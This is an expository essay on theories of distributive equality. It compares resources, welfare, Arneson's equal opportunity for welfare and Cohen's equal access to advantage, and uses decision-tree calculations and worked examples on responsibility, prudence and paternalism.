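# Equal opportunity for welfare and equal access to advantage: measures between resources and welfare

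## Why neither resources nor welfare seemed the right thing to equalize

Egalitarian theories of distributive justice hold that people should have equal amounts of something, at least so far as other values permit, but they disagree about what. An egalitarian has to choose, because people with equal incomes can be very unequally happy, and making them equally happy would require unequal incomes. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in *Equality of What?* (1979), put the question in the form that later writers took up. Philosophers call what is to be equalized a currency, a metric or an "equalisandum"; "measure of advantage" is a plainer name.

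In 1989, the philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen each proposed a new measure of equality because they were dissatisfied with the existing ones. Arneson's *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* proposed that people should face equally good prospects of welfare, whatever use they make of those prospects. Cohen's *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* proposed equal access to advantage, which includes both resources and welfare.

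An objection to a measure of equality has to show that people who are equal by that measure are still unequal in a way that ought to trouble an egalitarian. Some familiar complaints about equality don't show this. Finding out how happy everyone is would require intolerably intrusive officials, for instance, and parents who favour their own children upset any equal distribution. Cohen regards such points as reasons to pursue equality less far, not reasons to think that welfare, say, is the wrong thing to equalize.

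### The candidates

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compared people by their shares of primary goods, the things that every rational person presumably wants: rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. In his theory, basic liberties come first and must be equal, but the other goods may be unequal if the inequalities work to everyone's advantage, with priority for the people who have least.

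Ronald Dworkin preferred to equalize resources, in which he included a person's physical and mental powers as well as external goods. A division of resources passes his "envy test" when nobody would rather have someone else's bundle than their own. Dworkin imagined reaching such a division through an auction in which people with equal purchasing power bid for the things that suit their plans.

The third candidate was welfare, which has several meanings, and Cohen uses two of them. One is enjoyment, or more broadly any agreeable state of consciousness. The other is preference satisfaction. A person's preference is satisfied if the state of the world they prefer comes about, even if they never learn of it and get no pleasure from it. In this second sense, people can raise their own welfare by cultivating preferences that are easier to satisfy. Arneson also defines welfare as preference satisfaction,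 but he counts only the self-interested preferences a person would have after calm, fully informed and error-free reflection.

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, uses the case of a rich man drawing up his will to show how far welfare and resources can diverge. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third wants a costly political career, a fourth is a poet with humble needs and a fifth sculpts in expensive materials. If the father wants his children to be equal in welfare, he must take these differences into account and leave unequal legacies. If he wants them to be equal in resources, and they are already about equally wealthy, he may well divide the estate equally. Neither answer is comfortable, because most people think the blind child has a claim to more than a fifth and the playboy does not, with the politician and the sculptor somewhere in between.

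### The case against resources

Arneson starts with two people, Smith and Jones, who have similar tastes and abilities, except that Smith has a severe physical handicap that expensive crutches would remedy. If they receive identical shares of goods, Smith spends most of his on crutches, while Jones spends all of hers on her aims. It would be odd to call them equal in any sense worth caring about.

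Sen argues more generally that people need different amounts of goods to reach the same condition, depending on their health, climate, work and body size. He therefore calls comparing people by goods alone a kind of "fetishism", because it treats goods as the advantage, when advantage is a relation between goods and the person who has them. Rawls had defended setting aside cases such as disability because they distract our moral perception by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answers that leaving out disability for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake, and that differences in need are widespread anyway. Under Rawls's principle, a disabled person gets neither more nor less income because of the disability. Utilitarianism can do worse, because if the disabled person gets less additional utility from each unit of income, maximizing total utility means giving that person less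 than the others.

A defender of resources can account for Smith's case by counting his legs among his resources. On Dworkin's broad definition, Smith starts with less than Jones, so he should get the crutches on top of an equal share of everything else. But if legs are resources, so are talents, which are harder to equalize. No agency could train everybody to the same level, and what a talent is worth to its owner depends on the owner's plans. Because talents cannot be moved from one person to another, some economists explored the drastic solution of dividing up their ownership.

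Under this scheme, each member of a society of N people enters adult life holding a tradeable 1/N share in everybody, themselves included. A share is a block of someone's time during which the shareholder decides what work that person does. Everyone therefore starts with the same wealth, equal to the market value of an average person's time. Suppose everyone badly wants full control of their own time. They must then buy back the shares that others hold in them. Counting the share they already have, this costs the full market value of their time, so people whose time is worth less than the average can afford it and have wealth left over, while people whose time is worth more can't afford it.

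Suppose there are only two people, a surgeon whose fifty working hours a week would sell for 5,000 and a porter whose fifty hours would sell for 500. Each starts with half of the surgeon's time and half of the porter's, worth 2,750 in total. The porter buys all of his own time for 500 and has 2,250 left. The surgeon spends everything she has on her own time and gets only 27.5 of her fifty hours, so she works as somebody else directs for the other 22.5. Although they started with equal resources, she ends up far worse off than he does because she is more skilled.

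Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented and rejected the scheme that produces it. The scheme fails his own envy test because, as Cohen notes, the talented would envy the combination of work and income that the untalented enjoy. Dworkin instead kept labour out of the auction and dealt with unequal talents by asking what insurance people would have bought against lacking them.

Arneson thinks the problem extends beyond that scheme. He considers measuring people's chances of getting resources rather than the resources they hold. People have equal opportunity for resources if, whenever one of them can enter a lottery with resources as prizes, the others can enter an identical one with comparable effort. If Smith can reach a lucrative lottery by crossing the street and Jones must trek across a desert to reach hers, their opportunities are unequal. Suppose the prizes include slices of everyone's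 working time. Then the surgeon and the porter can enter the same lotteries with the same effort, but her own time still costs her much more than his costs him. A defender of resources cannot dismiss her wish to control her own labour as a costly taste she chose to acquire because, Arneson says, people in modern societies do not in fact choose whether to care about their personal liberty.

How much this proves against equalizing resources is open to dispute, since one could count personal liberty as a separate resource and keep it off the market. Arneson replies that anyone who adjusts the measure of resources just because it distributes welfare badly is already relying on welfare. That is a fair point, but a person may refuse to put labour on the market for reasons that have nothing to do with welfare, such as the thought that nobody should own rights in another human being. Arneson acknowledges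 a reply of this kind in a note, where he says that resources need not all be fully transferable, but he does not answer it. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources (2004)* disputes that the talented would envy the untalented in a labour auction, or that the auction would enslave the talented in particular, and argues that the auction is underdescribed. The case of the crutches is the stronger of the two objections, because the slavery of the talented tells against only one way of counting talents as resources, which Dworkin himself had given up.

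### The case against equal welfare

Equalizing welfare deals with the cases of both Smith and the surgeon. Smith would get the crutches if he would be worse off than Jones without them, and the surgeon would be owed compensation if her talent made her life go worse than the porter's. But equalizing welfare has other difficulties, and Rawls raised the two that shaped the later debate.

The first objection to equalizing welfare concerns offensive tastes. Some people take pleasure in discriminating against others or in seeing them less free. If only the amount of welfare matters, a society should count that pleasure as much as any other, and a bigot who is miserable because he has no one to look down on has a claim to help. Rawls held that such pleasures are wrong in themselves and ground no claim at all. Sen points out that the objection works with a weaker premise. If these pleasures merely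 count for less than equally intense pleasures from food or work, then welfare is not the only thing that matters. Cohen accepts the objection but thinks it calls for only a small change, which is to equalize inoffensive welfare. The bigot's case gives no reason to equalize income instead.

Rawls's second objection to equalizing welfare is about expensive tastes. He imagines one person who is content with a diet of milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Equal welfare would require a higher income for the epicure. Rawls argued that people help form their own preferences, so it is not unreasonable to hold them responsible for what they want and expect them to manage on a fair share. Equalizing primary goods would give the epicure nothing extra, which Rawls considered an advantage.

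Cohen and Arneson agree that the case of the epicure refutes equality of welfare, but both deny that it justifies equalizing primary goods instead. On Rawls's own account, subsidizing the epicure is unfair because he could have wanted something else. That reason applies only to shortfalls in welfare that people bring on themselves, so a measure based on it would exclude those shortfalls and count the rest. A measure of primary goods excludes them all, and so gives no compensation to the disabled person or the epicure. Equal opportunity for welfare separates the two cases by requiring that people have equally good chances of welfare and leaving them to bear any differences that result when they do.

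The same thought explains cases in which nobody's tastes are extravagant. Arneson describes two people with identical tastes, abilities and resources who freely gamble for high stakes, which leaves one rich and the other poor. He also describes someone who could have had as good a life as a neighbour but gave the time to saving whales. Neither the loser nor the campaigner has done anything wrong, but neither has a claim on grounds of equality to be brought back level. Dworkin had distinguished option luck, which is the luck of a gamble or risk that a person could have avoided, from brute luck, which is all other luck. Cohen thinks a large part of the egalitarian aim is to remove the influence of brute luck on who gets what. He contrasts a shopper who wastes money at Fortnum's, a luxury London grocer, because he cannot be bothered to walk to the street market, with a patient who has twice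 as much income as others but needs half of it for renal dialysis. Both turn money into welfare inefficiently, but the patient is unlucky, whereas making others pay for the shopper's waste would exploit them.

Rawls's supporters could answer that people are responsible for all their preferences, so no shortfall in welfare calls for compensation. Arneson finds the claim ambiguous. If it means that we controlled everything that shaped our preferences, it is always false; nobody can expect a person without the use of his legs to have developed a full set of aims that his disability does not hinder. It may instead mean that we could change our preferences now, at some cost. That would still allow compensation for preferences that are hard to satisfy, at least until people who took suitable steps to adapt could be as satisfied as others. Or it may mean that we identify with our preferences. In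 reply to this last version, Arneson imagines two poor tribes, alike except that one uses peyote in its ceremonies and the other a cactus drink. If the price of peyote soars, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning its religion.

Cohen adds that Rawls's stance on tastes fits badly with his stance on effort. Rawls thought that effort deserved no special reward, because natural abilities and circumstances influence people's willingness to make an effort, and nobody can separate out the part that is their own doing. Yet people also have only "some part" in forming their tastes, and Rawls makes them bear the entire cost of those. It is hard to see why partial responsibility should bring no reward for effort but full liability for tastes. Rawls had another defence, which relies less on control and more on the idea that it is appropriate to hold citizens accountable for their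 ends, whether or not they control them. The objection from unchosen tastes does not refute that view, but it does show that anyone who holds it can no longer appeal to the epicure's lack of self-discipline.

### A map of the measures

The disputes so far run along two lines, which Cohen separates in his criticism of Sen. Sen had proposed that both primary goods and utility leave out "capability", a person's being able to do certain basic things. Cohen thinks this word covers two discoveries. The first is that something lies between having goods and getting utility from them, as a person's state of nutrition lies between their food supply and their enjoyment of eating. The second is that one can ask what a person is able to do or get, not only what they have. Sen calls the conditions a person actually achieves "functionings". Cohen later coined "midfare" for what goods do for people apart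 from utility.

The measures therefore differ in what they count and in whether they count what a person has or what a person can get.

| What counts | The person has it | The person can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Equality of resources; Rawls's primary goods | Equal opportunity for resources; Dworkin's theory |
| What goods do for people | Functionings; midfare | Capability |
| Welfare | Equality of welfare | Equal opportunity for welfare |
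| Goods and welfare together | Equality of advantage | Equal access to advantage |

The rows for goods and for welfare show the four combinations that Arneson distinguishes: straight equality or equal opportunity, each applied to resources or to welfare. The placings of Rawls and Dworkin are approximate. Rawls's list of primary goods includes opportunities, so his measure also fits the right-hand column to a small degree. Dworkin's theory is in that column because it lets people's wealth differ when their choices have been more or less costly to others, and Arneson reads it as a version of equal opportunity for resources.

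People describe all the newer measures as lying between resources and welfare, but the map shows that they do so in different ways. Midfare is literally in between, since it comes after the food and before the enjoyment. Equal opportunity for welfare is in the welfare row because it counts only welfare. It is intermediate only in its verdicts, giving the same verdict as equality of welfare about Smith's crutches and the same verdict as equality of resources about the epicure. Access to advantage combines the two outer rows. Capability differs from equality of welfare on both axes. Some of these distances are smaller than others in practice, and Robeyns (2015), in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*, judges access to advantage and capability to be much more alike than different. She also notes that most capability theorists want everyone to have enough capability, which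 is a separate matter from equality and is not covered by the map.

Arneson complains that Dworkin compared equal opportunity for resources with straight equality of welfare, two measures that differ both in what they equalize and in whether they equalize opportunities or outcomes. The epicure is an objection to equality of welfare because it equalizes outcomes, and switching from welfare to goods doesn't fix that. Smith's crutches are an objection to equalizing goods, whether as outcomes or as opportunities. Equal opportunity for welfare avoids both objections, but so do capability and equal access to advantage. Choosing among these three requires other cases, above all that of the disabled person who is happy despite the disability.

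## Arneson's decision tree: comparing whole lives by the options they offer

To judge whether two people have equally good chances of welfare, we have to value every life each of them could lead. Arneson draws each person's future as a branching tree, works out the expected welfare of each course through it, and compares people's courses from best to worst. He defines an opportunity as a chance of getting a good if one seeks it, so a course counts for the welfare it would bring a person if they took it, whether or not they do.

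### The preferences that count

Welfare in the tree is the satisfaction of a person's ideally considered, self-interested preferences. Arneson weights each preference by its importance to the person and leaves out what people want only as a means to something else. A difficulty is that ideal deliberation may produce preferences the person will never have.

Arneson deals with this by splitting the deliberation into two stages. A person's first-best preferences are those they would have if the results of ideal deliberation could correct their actual preferences at no cost. Their second-best preferences also take account of how strongly they would resist advice, what it would cost to educate them out of that resistance, and how likely anyone is to provide such an education in their lifetime. Arneson imagines having a character firmly set on cheap thrills, which his first-best preferences don't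 include. A friend who wanted a birthday present to do him as much good as possible should probably still bring jug wine rather than a volume of Shelley's poems. Arneson uses the second-best preferences in the tree where the two kinds differ.

This advice is sensible for presents but fits less well in a theory of justice, because the likelihood that someone will receive an education depends partly on how their society treats them. If a society never teaches its poor to read poetry, their second-best preferences will be for wine, which is easier to supply, and their opportunities will look better than they otherwise would. Arneson concedes in a note that a view like his seems to need an account of healthy preference formation that does not rest on preferences.

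### Building the tree

Arneson imagines two people coming of age. Each can choose among actions, and each action has possible outcomes. In the simplest case, we know the probability of each outcome given the action. Each outcome leads to further choices, and so on, until the tree contains every complete life the person could have.

Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, gives a small example of a decision tree. At some points the person chooses, and at others nature or someone else's choice determines what happens. At the outset, there is a 20 per cent chance of an event that leaves her with a life worth 0 and no choices to make. Otherwise, she chooses between a life worth 5 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a life worth 30 and a 90 per cent chance of one worth 2.

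The tree contains four possible lives, worth 0, 5, 30 and 2. She cannot simply choose the life worth 30, though. All she can do is resolve to gamble if she gets the chance, and from the start of the tree that is worth 0.8 × (0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2) = 3.84. Resolving to play safe is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. A comparison of opportunities should therefore rank courses of life, where a course settles what the person will do at every point of choice she might reach. Arneson's original wording runs lives and courses together, but Arneson (1999), in *Equality of Opportunity for Welfare Defended and Recanted*, attaches a definite expected welfare to each lifetime sequence of choices. If a course *s* could turn out in *m* ways, with probabilities *p* and levels of welfare *u*, its value is

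W(s) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₘuₘ

Each *u* measures a whole life, including how the person feels about the choices they faced. A farmer's daughter may want a real alternative to farming even if she would never take it, and someone else may hate having to settle on a career at eighteen. Two trees that lead to the same careers and incomes can therefore differ in value.

The formula multiplies welfare numbers by probabilities, which makes sense only if the distances between the numbers mean something. Comparing two people also requires a common scale. Arneson points out that equality of welfare presupposes such a scale, and so does his own measure.

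### Comparing two people's trees

List each person's courses in order of value, so that W₁(A) is the value of A's best course, W₂(A) the value of A's second-best, and so on. On Arneson's 1989 definition, A and B have equivalent options when

W₁(A) = W₁(B), W₂(A) = W₂(B), …, Wₙ(A) = Wₙ(B)

Voorhoeve, in *Equal Opportunity, Equality, and Responsibility*, makes explicit that the two lists must also be equally long. Arneson adds a separate condition to allow for people's unequal ability to use their options, but we assume for now that everyone is equally able.

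Suppose Smith and Jones are both eighteen, and training as a vet is worth 80 to each of them. If Smith doesn't train, he can join his family's firm, worth 60, or live on odd jobs in a flat his parents own, worth 40. Jones's family has no firm or flat, and her other two options are worth 30 and 10.

In a 1995 postscript, Arneson restated his view to clarify it. His first, rough statement was that people have equal opportunity when each would have the same expected welfare if they behaved with perfect prudence. Smith and Jones are equal by that standard, because each has a prudent course worth 80. They are unequal by the 1989 definition, because Smith's second- and third-best options are each worth 30 more than Jones's. Arneson later described the 1989 version as more demanding.

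The difference matters because few people always choose their best option. If Smith and Jones both choose their second best, he loses 20 and she loses 50. Her choice explains why she has less than 80, but it doesn't explain why she has 30 less than Smith, who chose no better than she did. Anyone who wants inequalities to reflect people's choices should therefore care about the whole list of options. Voorhoeve argues that when people's lists match at every place, any inequality that results from choosing among the options is entirely due to choices for which the choosers are responsible. The economist John Roemer's method of measuring opportunity similarly compares people who have made the same degree of effort.

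Vallentyne agrees that second-best courses matter to people who make mistakes, but he thinks that a match at every place is more than equality requires. A slightly worse best course might be exactly offset by a better second-best one. He suggests weighting each course by the probability that the person will take it. Suppose everyone has a 70 per cent chance of taking their best course, a 20 per cent chance of taking the second and a 10 per cent chance of taking the third, and add a third person, Brown:

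| | Value of courses | Prudent course only | Weighted by likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 80, 60, 40 | 80 | 72 |
| Jones | 80, 30, 10 | 80 | 63 |
| Brown | 78, 67, 40 | 78 | 72 |

By the weighted figures, Jones is well behind Smith, as he is under the 1989 definition, but Smith and Brown are level. Voorhoeve would say that Smith and Brown have equally valuable sets of options, though not equal sets. It is hard to see what Brown could complain about. Vallentyne sees little reason to insist on the stricter condition, and suggests that Arneson may have been defining sets with the same structure of payoffs rather than sets of the same value.

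One problem with weighting is that it assigns probabilities to the choices of people whom the theory regards as responsible for choosing, which Vallentyne calls a deep and troubling issue. He suggests that a range of probabilities might replace a single figure. An average can also hide a serious risk of a terrible life, so he leaves room for a more cautious method, even one based only on the worst possible result. If having choices is good in itself, as some people think, calculating from outcomes alone will miss part of what an option is worth.

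### Adding a near-copy of the best course

A rule that compares lists place by place also depends on what counts as a separate course. Suppose Smith's neighbour, Green, also has courses worth 80, 60 and 40, so the two have equal opportunity by the 1989 definition. Smith then gains another course, worth 79, in which he becomes a vet exactly as before but has to take his holidays in November instead of June. His list is now 80, 79, 60, 40, against Green's 80, 60, 40. Smith is 19 ahead at the second place and 20 ahead at the third, and he has a fourth course where Green has none, although he has gained only the option of a slightly worse holiday.

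Such cases are common, because almost any life could be lived with the holidays taken in a different month. The length of a list therefore depends on how finely someone has drawn the tree.

*Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) compares two established rules from economics for ranking sets of options. The "leximax" rule compares the best options in two sets, then the next best if those are tied, and so on down the list. The "indirect utility" rule values a set by its best option alone. Arneson's 1989 test determines only whether two people are equal, and leximax is a natural way to extend it into a ranking of who has more. Indirect utility corresponds to his rough statement of 1995.

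Under leximax, every extra option is a gain. In an example Potoms and Lauwers take from Sen, someone with twelve equally good options acquires a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn, and is better off by leximax. The 1989 definition has the same weakness, since Smith and Green would count as unequal even if Smith's extra course were worth 1. Indirect utility avoids the problem by counting only the best option, but it therefore ignores how little Jones has to fall back on.

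As a compromise, Potoms and Lauwers propose comparing the best options and, if they are equally good, counting how many options are tied for best. The beheading then adds nothing, but an exact copy of the best option still does. Counting both options seems right if Smith could be either a vet or a composer and both lives are worth 80, but wrong if he could be a vet with either of two holiday dates. The welfare numbers are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those numbers cannot treat the cases differently.

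A defender of the 1989 definition could merge courses that differ only trivially, but would then need a standard of triviality, which Arneson does not supply. Vallentyne's weighting handles such courses better. If Smith's 70 per cent chance of taking his best course is split evenly between the two holiday versions, the value of his options falls only from 72 to 71.65. If the extra version makes him more likely to become a vet at all, the value rises, as it should, because he is less likely to end up doing odd jobs. If he likes having a choice of dates, the tree already includes that preference in the value of each life.

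The place-by-place rule is therefore a sufficient test of equal opportunity, because if two people's lists match at every place, neither has worse options. But it fails as a definition, because people can have equally good options even when their lists don't match.

### Why measure what people could have had?

An egalitarian might care more about what people actually get than about the options shown in the tree. Arneson prefers opportunity because he thinks it is morally fitting to hold people responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their voluntary choices, including the consequences for their own welfare. In each of his three supporting cases, two people start out equally well placed and one ends up with less.

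In one case a person gambles and loses, and in another a person puts saving the whales ahead of personal welfare. On the decision tree, each had options as good as their counterpart's. In the remaining case, one person voluntarily cultivates an expensive preference and another does not. Arneson specifies that the new preference is not "cognitively superior" to the one it replaces, meaning it is no closer to what the person would want after ideal deliberation. Otherwise the change might not be a loss, because satisfying a better-founded preference counts for more.

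Arneson does not treat these people's lower welfare as a penalty. He holds that practical reason does not require anyone to maximize their own satisfaction. The campaigner's course ranks lower on the list only because the tree leaves out preferences that are not self-interested, and it may still have been an admirable way to spend a life.

The expensive preference is the clearest case, provided that the person knew what it would cost and could easily have done without it. The gambler chose to take a risk, but not to lose. The winner chose the same risk, so luck explains why only one of them is now rich. The case works only if accepting a gamble also means accepting its result. The campaigner could lack a claim to equal welfare and still have some other claim to help. In *Description of Research*, Arneson credits Nir Eyal with making him see that there can be "virtuous imprudence", as when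 someone reasonably gives up their own prospects for the sake of greater gains to others. He now thinks that such a sacrifice is itself a reason to help the person who made it.

All three cases also assume that people are sometimes responsible for their choices. Arneson accepts that if hard determinism is true, so that every choice has causes that rule out responsibility for it, equal opportunity for welfare and equality of welfare amount to the same thing.

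### Equality that later choices may undo

Equal opportunity at one moment rarely lasts, because every choice closes off some branches of the tree. Arneson imagines two people who have equal opportunity on Monday. On Tuesday, one makes a choice, or behaves negligently, and has worse prospects from then on. If equality had to hold at every moment, someone would have to restore it on Wednesday, and neither person would bear the consequences of their conduct.

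He therefore defines an "extended sense" of equal opportunity. People have it if their opportunities are equal at some time and any later inequality comes from voluntary choices, or from differences in negligence, for which they are rightly held responsible. Including negligence matters because people often damage their prospects without choosing to, for example by never getting round to renewing a professional licence.

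The 1989 wording of the definition requires equality only at "some time". Two people whose opportunities were very unequal until age forty, and equal on one day after that, would satisfy its literal wording. The 1995 postscript fixes this by requiring equality at the onset of adulthood and comparing expected welfare over a whole life.

Vallentyne finds that starting point implausible if adulthood means being capable of rational agency, because the measure would leave out people with severe mental impairments who never reach it. He describes an alternative that starts when a person first becomes sentient. The philosopher Clare Chambers objects to relying on any single moment. As Stanford University's *Equality of Opportunity for Welfare* summarizes her argument, two applicants may have an equal opportunity to get a college place, but the one who gets it is then better qualified, so their next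 opportunities are unequal.

The extended sense gives a partial answer, since it permits the later inequality only when choice or negligence accounts for it. It permits the inequality if one applicant idled while the other worked, but not if both worked equally hard and an examiner chose between them by tossing a coin. Arneson later revised the view because equal prospects can end unequally through luck.

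### When preferences change

In the 1989 definition, a person's "best" course means the most prudent one. Arneson denies in a note that this is the course with the highest expected satisfaction. He writes that people's preferences change over their lives, and that prudence as he conceives it depends on a person's actual preferences in ways he does not try to describe.

Some changes of preference cause little trouble. Arneson considers a Buddhist who becomes a Hindu and is right that his new religious preference is better founded than his old one. Satisfying the new preference then counts for more, so his welfare need not have fallen even if he finds Hindu ideals harder to live up to. If a conversion does lower someone's prospects, Arneson suggests that it may count as voluntary or negligent. This is less convincing, because people do not ordinarily choose what persuades them, and a sincere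 convert need not have been careless.

Preference changes are harder to deal with when neither the old nor the new preferences are better founded. Voorhoeve's example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, acquire a banker's preferences and succeed in banking. Nobody would coerce or deceive him. But Paul cares about which preferences he has as well as whether he satisfies them, and at present he would hate to become someone who cares nothing for art.

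Voorhoeve measures Paul's satisfaction on a scale from 0, for what he regards as the worst combination of circumstances and preferences, to 1, for the best. A score of 0.8 for life as a struggling artist means that Paul would be indifferent between that life and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the best combination and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. Being a successful banker with a banker's tastes scores only 0.3 by his present preferences, but 1 by the preferences he would have as a banker.

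If the tree uses the preferences Paul would have at the time, banking scores 1 and art 0.8, and the measure gives no weight to his wish to remain the kind of person he is. If it uses his present preferences throughout, he will score 0.3 as a banker while regarding his life as the best possible. Turning him back into a struggling artist would then count as a great improvement, although he would see it as a disaster. Averaging the two sets of preferences according to how long he holds each has the faults of both. After thirty years with an artist's preferences and ten with a banker's, evening classes in art appreciation would count as raising his welfare even if he saw no point in them.

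In his note, Arneson rules out simply taking the highest number but gives no other procedure, so the comparison between people is incomplete. Suppose the best course open to Paul's neighbour is worth 0.8. Paul and his neighbour have equally good best courses if Paul's is art, but Paul is ahead if his is banking.

Voorhoeve concludes that no measure based on the degree of preference satisfaction can always respect people's own view of their good. He recommends measuring welfare by a list of goods and conditions that people with different values can all recognize as important. Arneson has also abandoned preference satisfaction, in favour of an objective list that includes enjoyment, achievement, knowledge, love and friendship. Either list could be used with the tree, which requires only a number for each whole life. But Arneson regards the weighting of the goods on his list as an open question,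 and until that question is settled, no one can use his list to assign those numbers.

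## When an option is really available: knowledge, judgement and self-control

Two people can have identical decision trees, yet one can be much better placed because they are much better at finding the good branches and staying on them. Arneson concedes this right after giving his 1989 definition, which he calls incomplete. People differ in how aware they are of their options, how well they choose among them, and whether they have the strength of character to carry out a choice. He describes this as "negotiating" one's options, so these capacities can together be called "negotiating ability".

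Three school-leavers may have the same university course on their decision trees and each miss out on it for a different reason. One has never heard of bursaries. Another knows about them but cannot work out whether a loan would leave her better or worse off. A third works this out, applies and wins a place, but stops going to lectures in November.

### Effectively equivalent options

Arneson therefore requires people's options to be "effectively equivalent", which can happen in three ways. In the simplest, the options are equivalent and people are equally good at negotiating them. For example, two sisters might have the same choice of apprenticeships and be equally well informed, sensible and steady. They would also meet this condition if both were equally bad at managing their affairs, because it only compares their abilities with each other.

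Alternatively, the options are unequal in a way that exactly offsets an inequality in ability. A man who is bad at remembering deadlines might have a slightly better range of jobs to choose from than his neighbour, just enough to make up for what he will lose by applying late for some of them.

Finally, people may have equivalent options but unequal abilities to use them, for reasons they are properly held responsible for. Two trainees start out with the same powers of concentration, and one knowingly ruins his through years of heavy drinking. He now gets less out of the same options, but on Arneson's view he has no complaint of inequality.

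### Two people with the same tree

Suppose that Smith and Jones now have just two courses each: training as a vet, worth 80, and dropping out to live on odd jobs, worth 40. Their trees match at every place. Smith has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to the training. Jones has only a 50 per cent chance, because she finds it much harder to stay in and study when her friends are going out. Their expected welfare is then

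Smith: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76

Jones: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60

These figures don't show that Jones has less opportunity than Smith. Voorhoeve distinguishes between valuing a set of options by what people can achieve through their choices and valuing it by how well they end up. He favours the former, and by that standard Smith and Jones both have 80. But he assumes that people choose "under adequate conditions of choice", and it is not obvious that Jones does. If she drops out because she would rather see her friends and knows what she will lose, her opportunity is as good as Smith's, and 60 only predicts how well she will end up. If she drops out because she has much less self-control than he has, through no fault of her own, then 80 overstates her opportunity.

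Arneson's 1995 postscript has a similar example about judgement. Suppose that finding the prudent course takes a mathematical calculation. One person does it easily, another cannot do it, and a third can do it only with great difficulty or acute discomfort. The tree already includes everything that affects how well a life goes, including any misery involved in choosing. If the calculation lowers the third person's welfare by 5 units, her best course is worth 75 instead of 80, and her tree no longer matches the others. Adjusting the tree and then also compensating her for low ability would count the same discomfort twice. The person who cannot do the calculation still has a best course worth 80, but he is less likely to take it.

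### More resources, help, or fewer options

There are several ways to bring Jones up to Smith's 76, and they differ in what they change.

| Remedy | Value of Jones's courses | Chance that she keeps to the training | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80, 40 | 50% | 60 |
| Improve both courses | 96, 56 | 50% | 76 |
| Improve only the fallback | 80, 72 | 50% | 76 |
| Help her to persist | 80, 40 | 90% | 76 |
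| Remove the fallback | 80 | 100% | 80 |

Extra resources close the gap on average but not in every case. If both of Jones's courses improve by 16 and she happens to finish her training, she ends up with 96, well ahead of Smith if he has also finished. Improving only the fallback avoids putting her ahead in this way, but it makes dropping out nearly as good as qualifying, so she may well drop out more often.

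Help changes the odds without changing the courses. A tutor who telephones Jones on Sunday evenings might raise her chance of finishing to 70 per cent, which would bring her to 68 and close half the gap. Cohen has a rule that favours this kind of remedy. Someone who could not have avoided a disadvantage but could now overcome it can ask others to subsidize the effort. They cannot expect compensation for simply living with it, unless overcoming it would cost more than compensating for it. So if the tutor is cheaper than the extra resources, Jones has a claim to the tutor.

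Removing the fallback seems to do best, since it puts both of them at 80. But this assumes that nothing worse takes its place, and a fallback that tempts one person may protect another from a worse outcome. Suppose that people who can no longer leave for odd jobs sometimes break down and end up with a life worth 0. Jones then gains only if she finishes more than 75 per cent of the time, while Smith, who had 76 to begin with, gains only if he finishes more than 95 per cent of the time.

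### Guardrails, pensions and drug bans

Arneson's examples of adjusting for people's different abilities range from mild to coercive. Guardrails and warning signs at the edge of a cliff don't help alert and cautious visitors to a national park, but may prevent injuries to inattentive ones. Compulsory saving for old age brings the prospects of short-sighted people closer to those of people who plan ahead. Bans on dangerous recreational drugs can serve a similar function, and Arneson calls these bans paternalistic.

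Paternalism usually means interfering with people's choices, against their will, for their own good. By that definition a warning sign is not paternalistic, because people may ignore it. A guardrail interferes only with someone who wants to go over the edge. Compulsory saving overrides what some people would choose to do with part of their income, and a ban removes an option altogether.

Even a ban is not paternalistic towards everyone it affects. Suppose Smith can take a drug on occasional weekends and have a welfare level of 82. If Jones took it, she would have an even chance of the same life or an addiction that leaves her with 40, so her expected welfare would be 61. Without the drug, both would have 80. A ban therefore lowers Smith's welfare by 2 and raises Jones's expected welfare by 19. It restricts Smith to give Jones the same prospects as he has, not to protect him from himself.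 The ban is paternalistic towards Jones if she would rather take the risk, but not if she wants the drug out of her reach, because then it does what she would have done for herself.

The tree partly reflects such attitudes. If Jones hates having other people manage her, life under the ban is worth less than 80 to her. She may also think that what she takes is nobody else's business, however well her life would go under a ban. That isn't a claim about her welfare, so a measure of opportunity for welfare can't count it. Such a measure ranks a ban above a warning sign whenever the ban does more to equalize people's prospects, so any limit on paternalism has to rest on something else. Arneson can accept this, since he holds that other values should sometimes outweigh equality.

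One argument for guardrails and compulsory pensions is that they apply to everybody, so nobody has to be shown to be careless to benefit. To pay Jones extra, an official would first have to establish that she is bad at running her life. Stanford University's overview lists "shameful revelations" among the objections to theories of this kind, and credits the philosopher Jonathan Wolff with the argument that having to make them would damage self-respect. This favours general measures that place little burden on prudent people, such as guardrails. It is less persuasive for a drug ban, which spares Jones the embarrassment but restricts everyone.

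### How much prudence is it reasonable to expect?

In his 1995 postscript, Arneson replaces the three routes to effective equivalence with a single standard of reasonable prudence, which varies with each person's abilities to make choices and carry them out. People have what he calls "true" equal opportunity for welfare when each would have the same expected welfare over a whole life if, from the start of adulthood, each behaved as prudently as could reasonably be expected of them.

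In the example, someone who keeps to the training with probability *r* has an expected welfare of

80r + 40(1 − r) = 40 + 40r

If it is reasonable to expect Smith to persist with probability *r*ₛ and Jones with probability *r*ⱼ, society should make up a gap of 40(*r*ₛ − *r*ⱼ). Let *r*ₛ be 0.9, and suppose that Jones's actual chance of finishing is 50 per cent. If 50 per cent is the most we could reasonably expect of her, she has a claim to the full 16. If she could reasonably manage 70 per cent, she has a claim to 8 and must bear the other 8 herself. If she could do as well as Smith, she has no claim.

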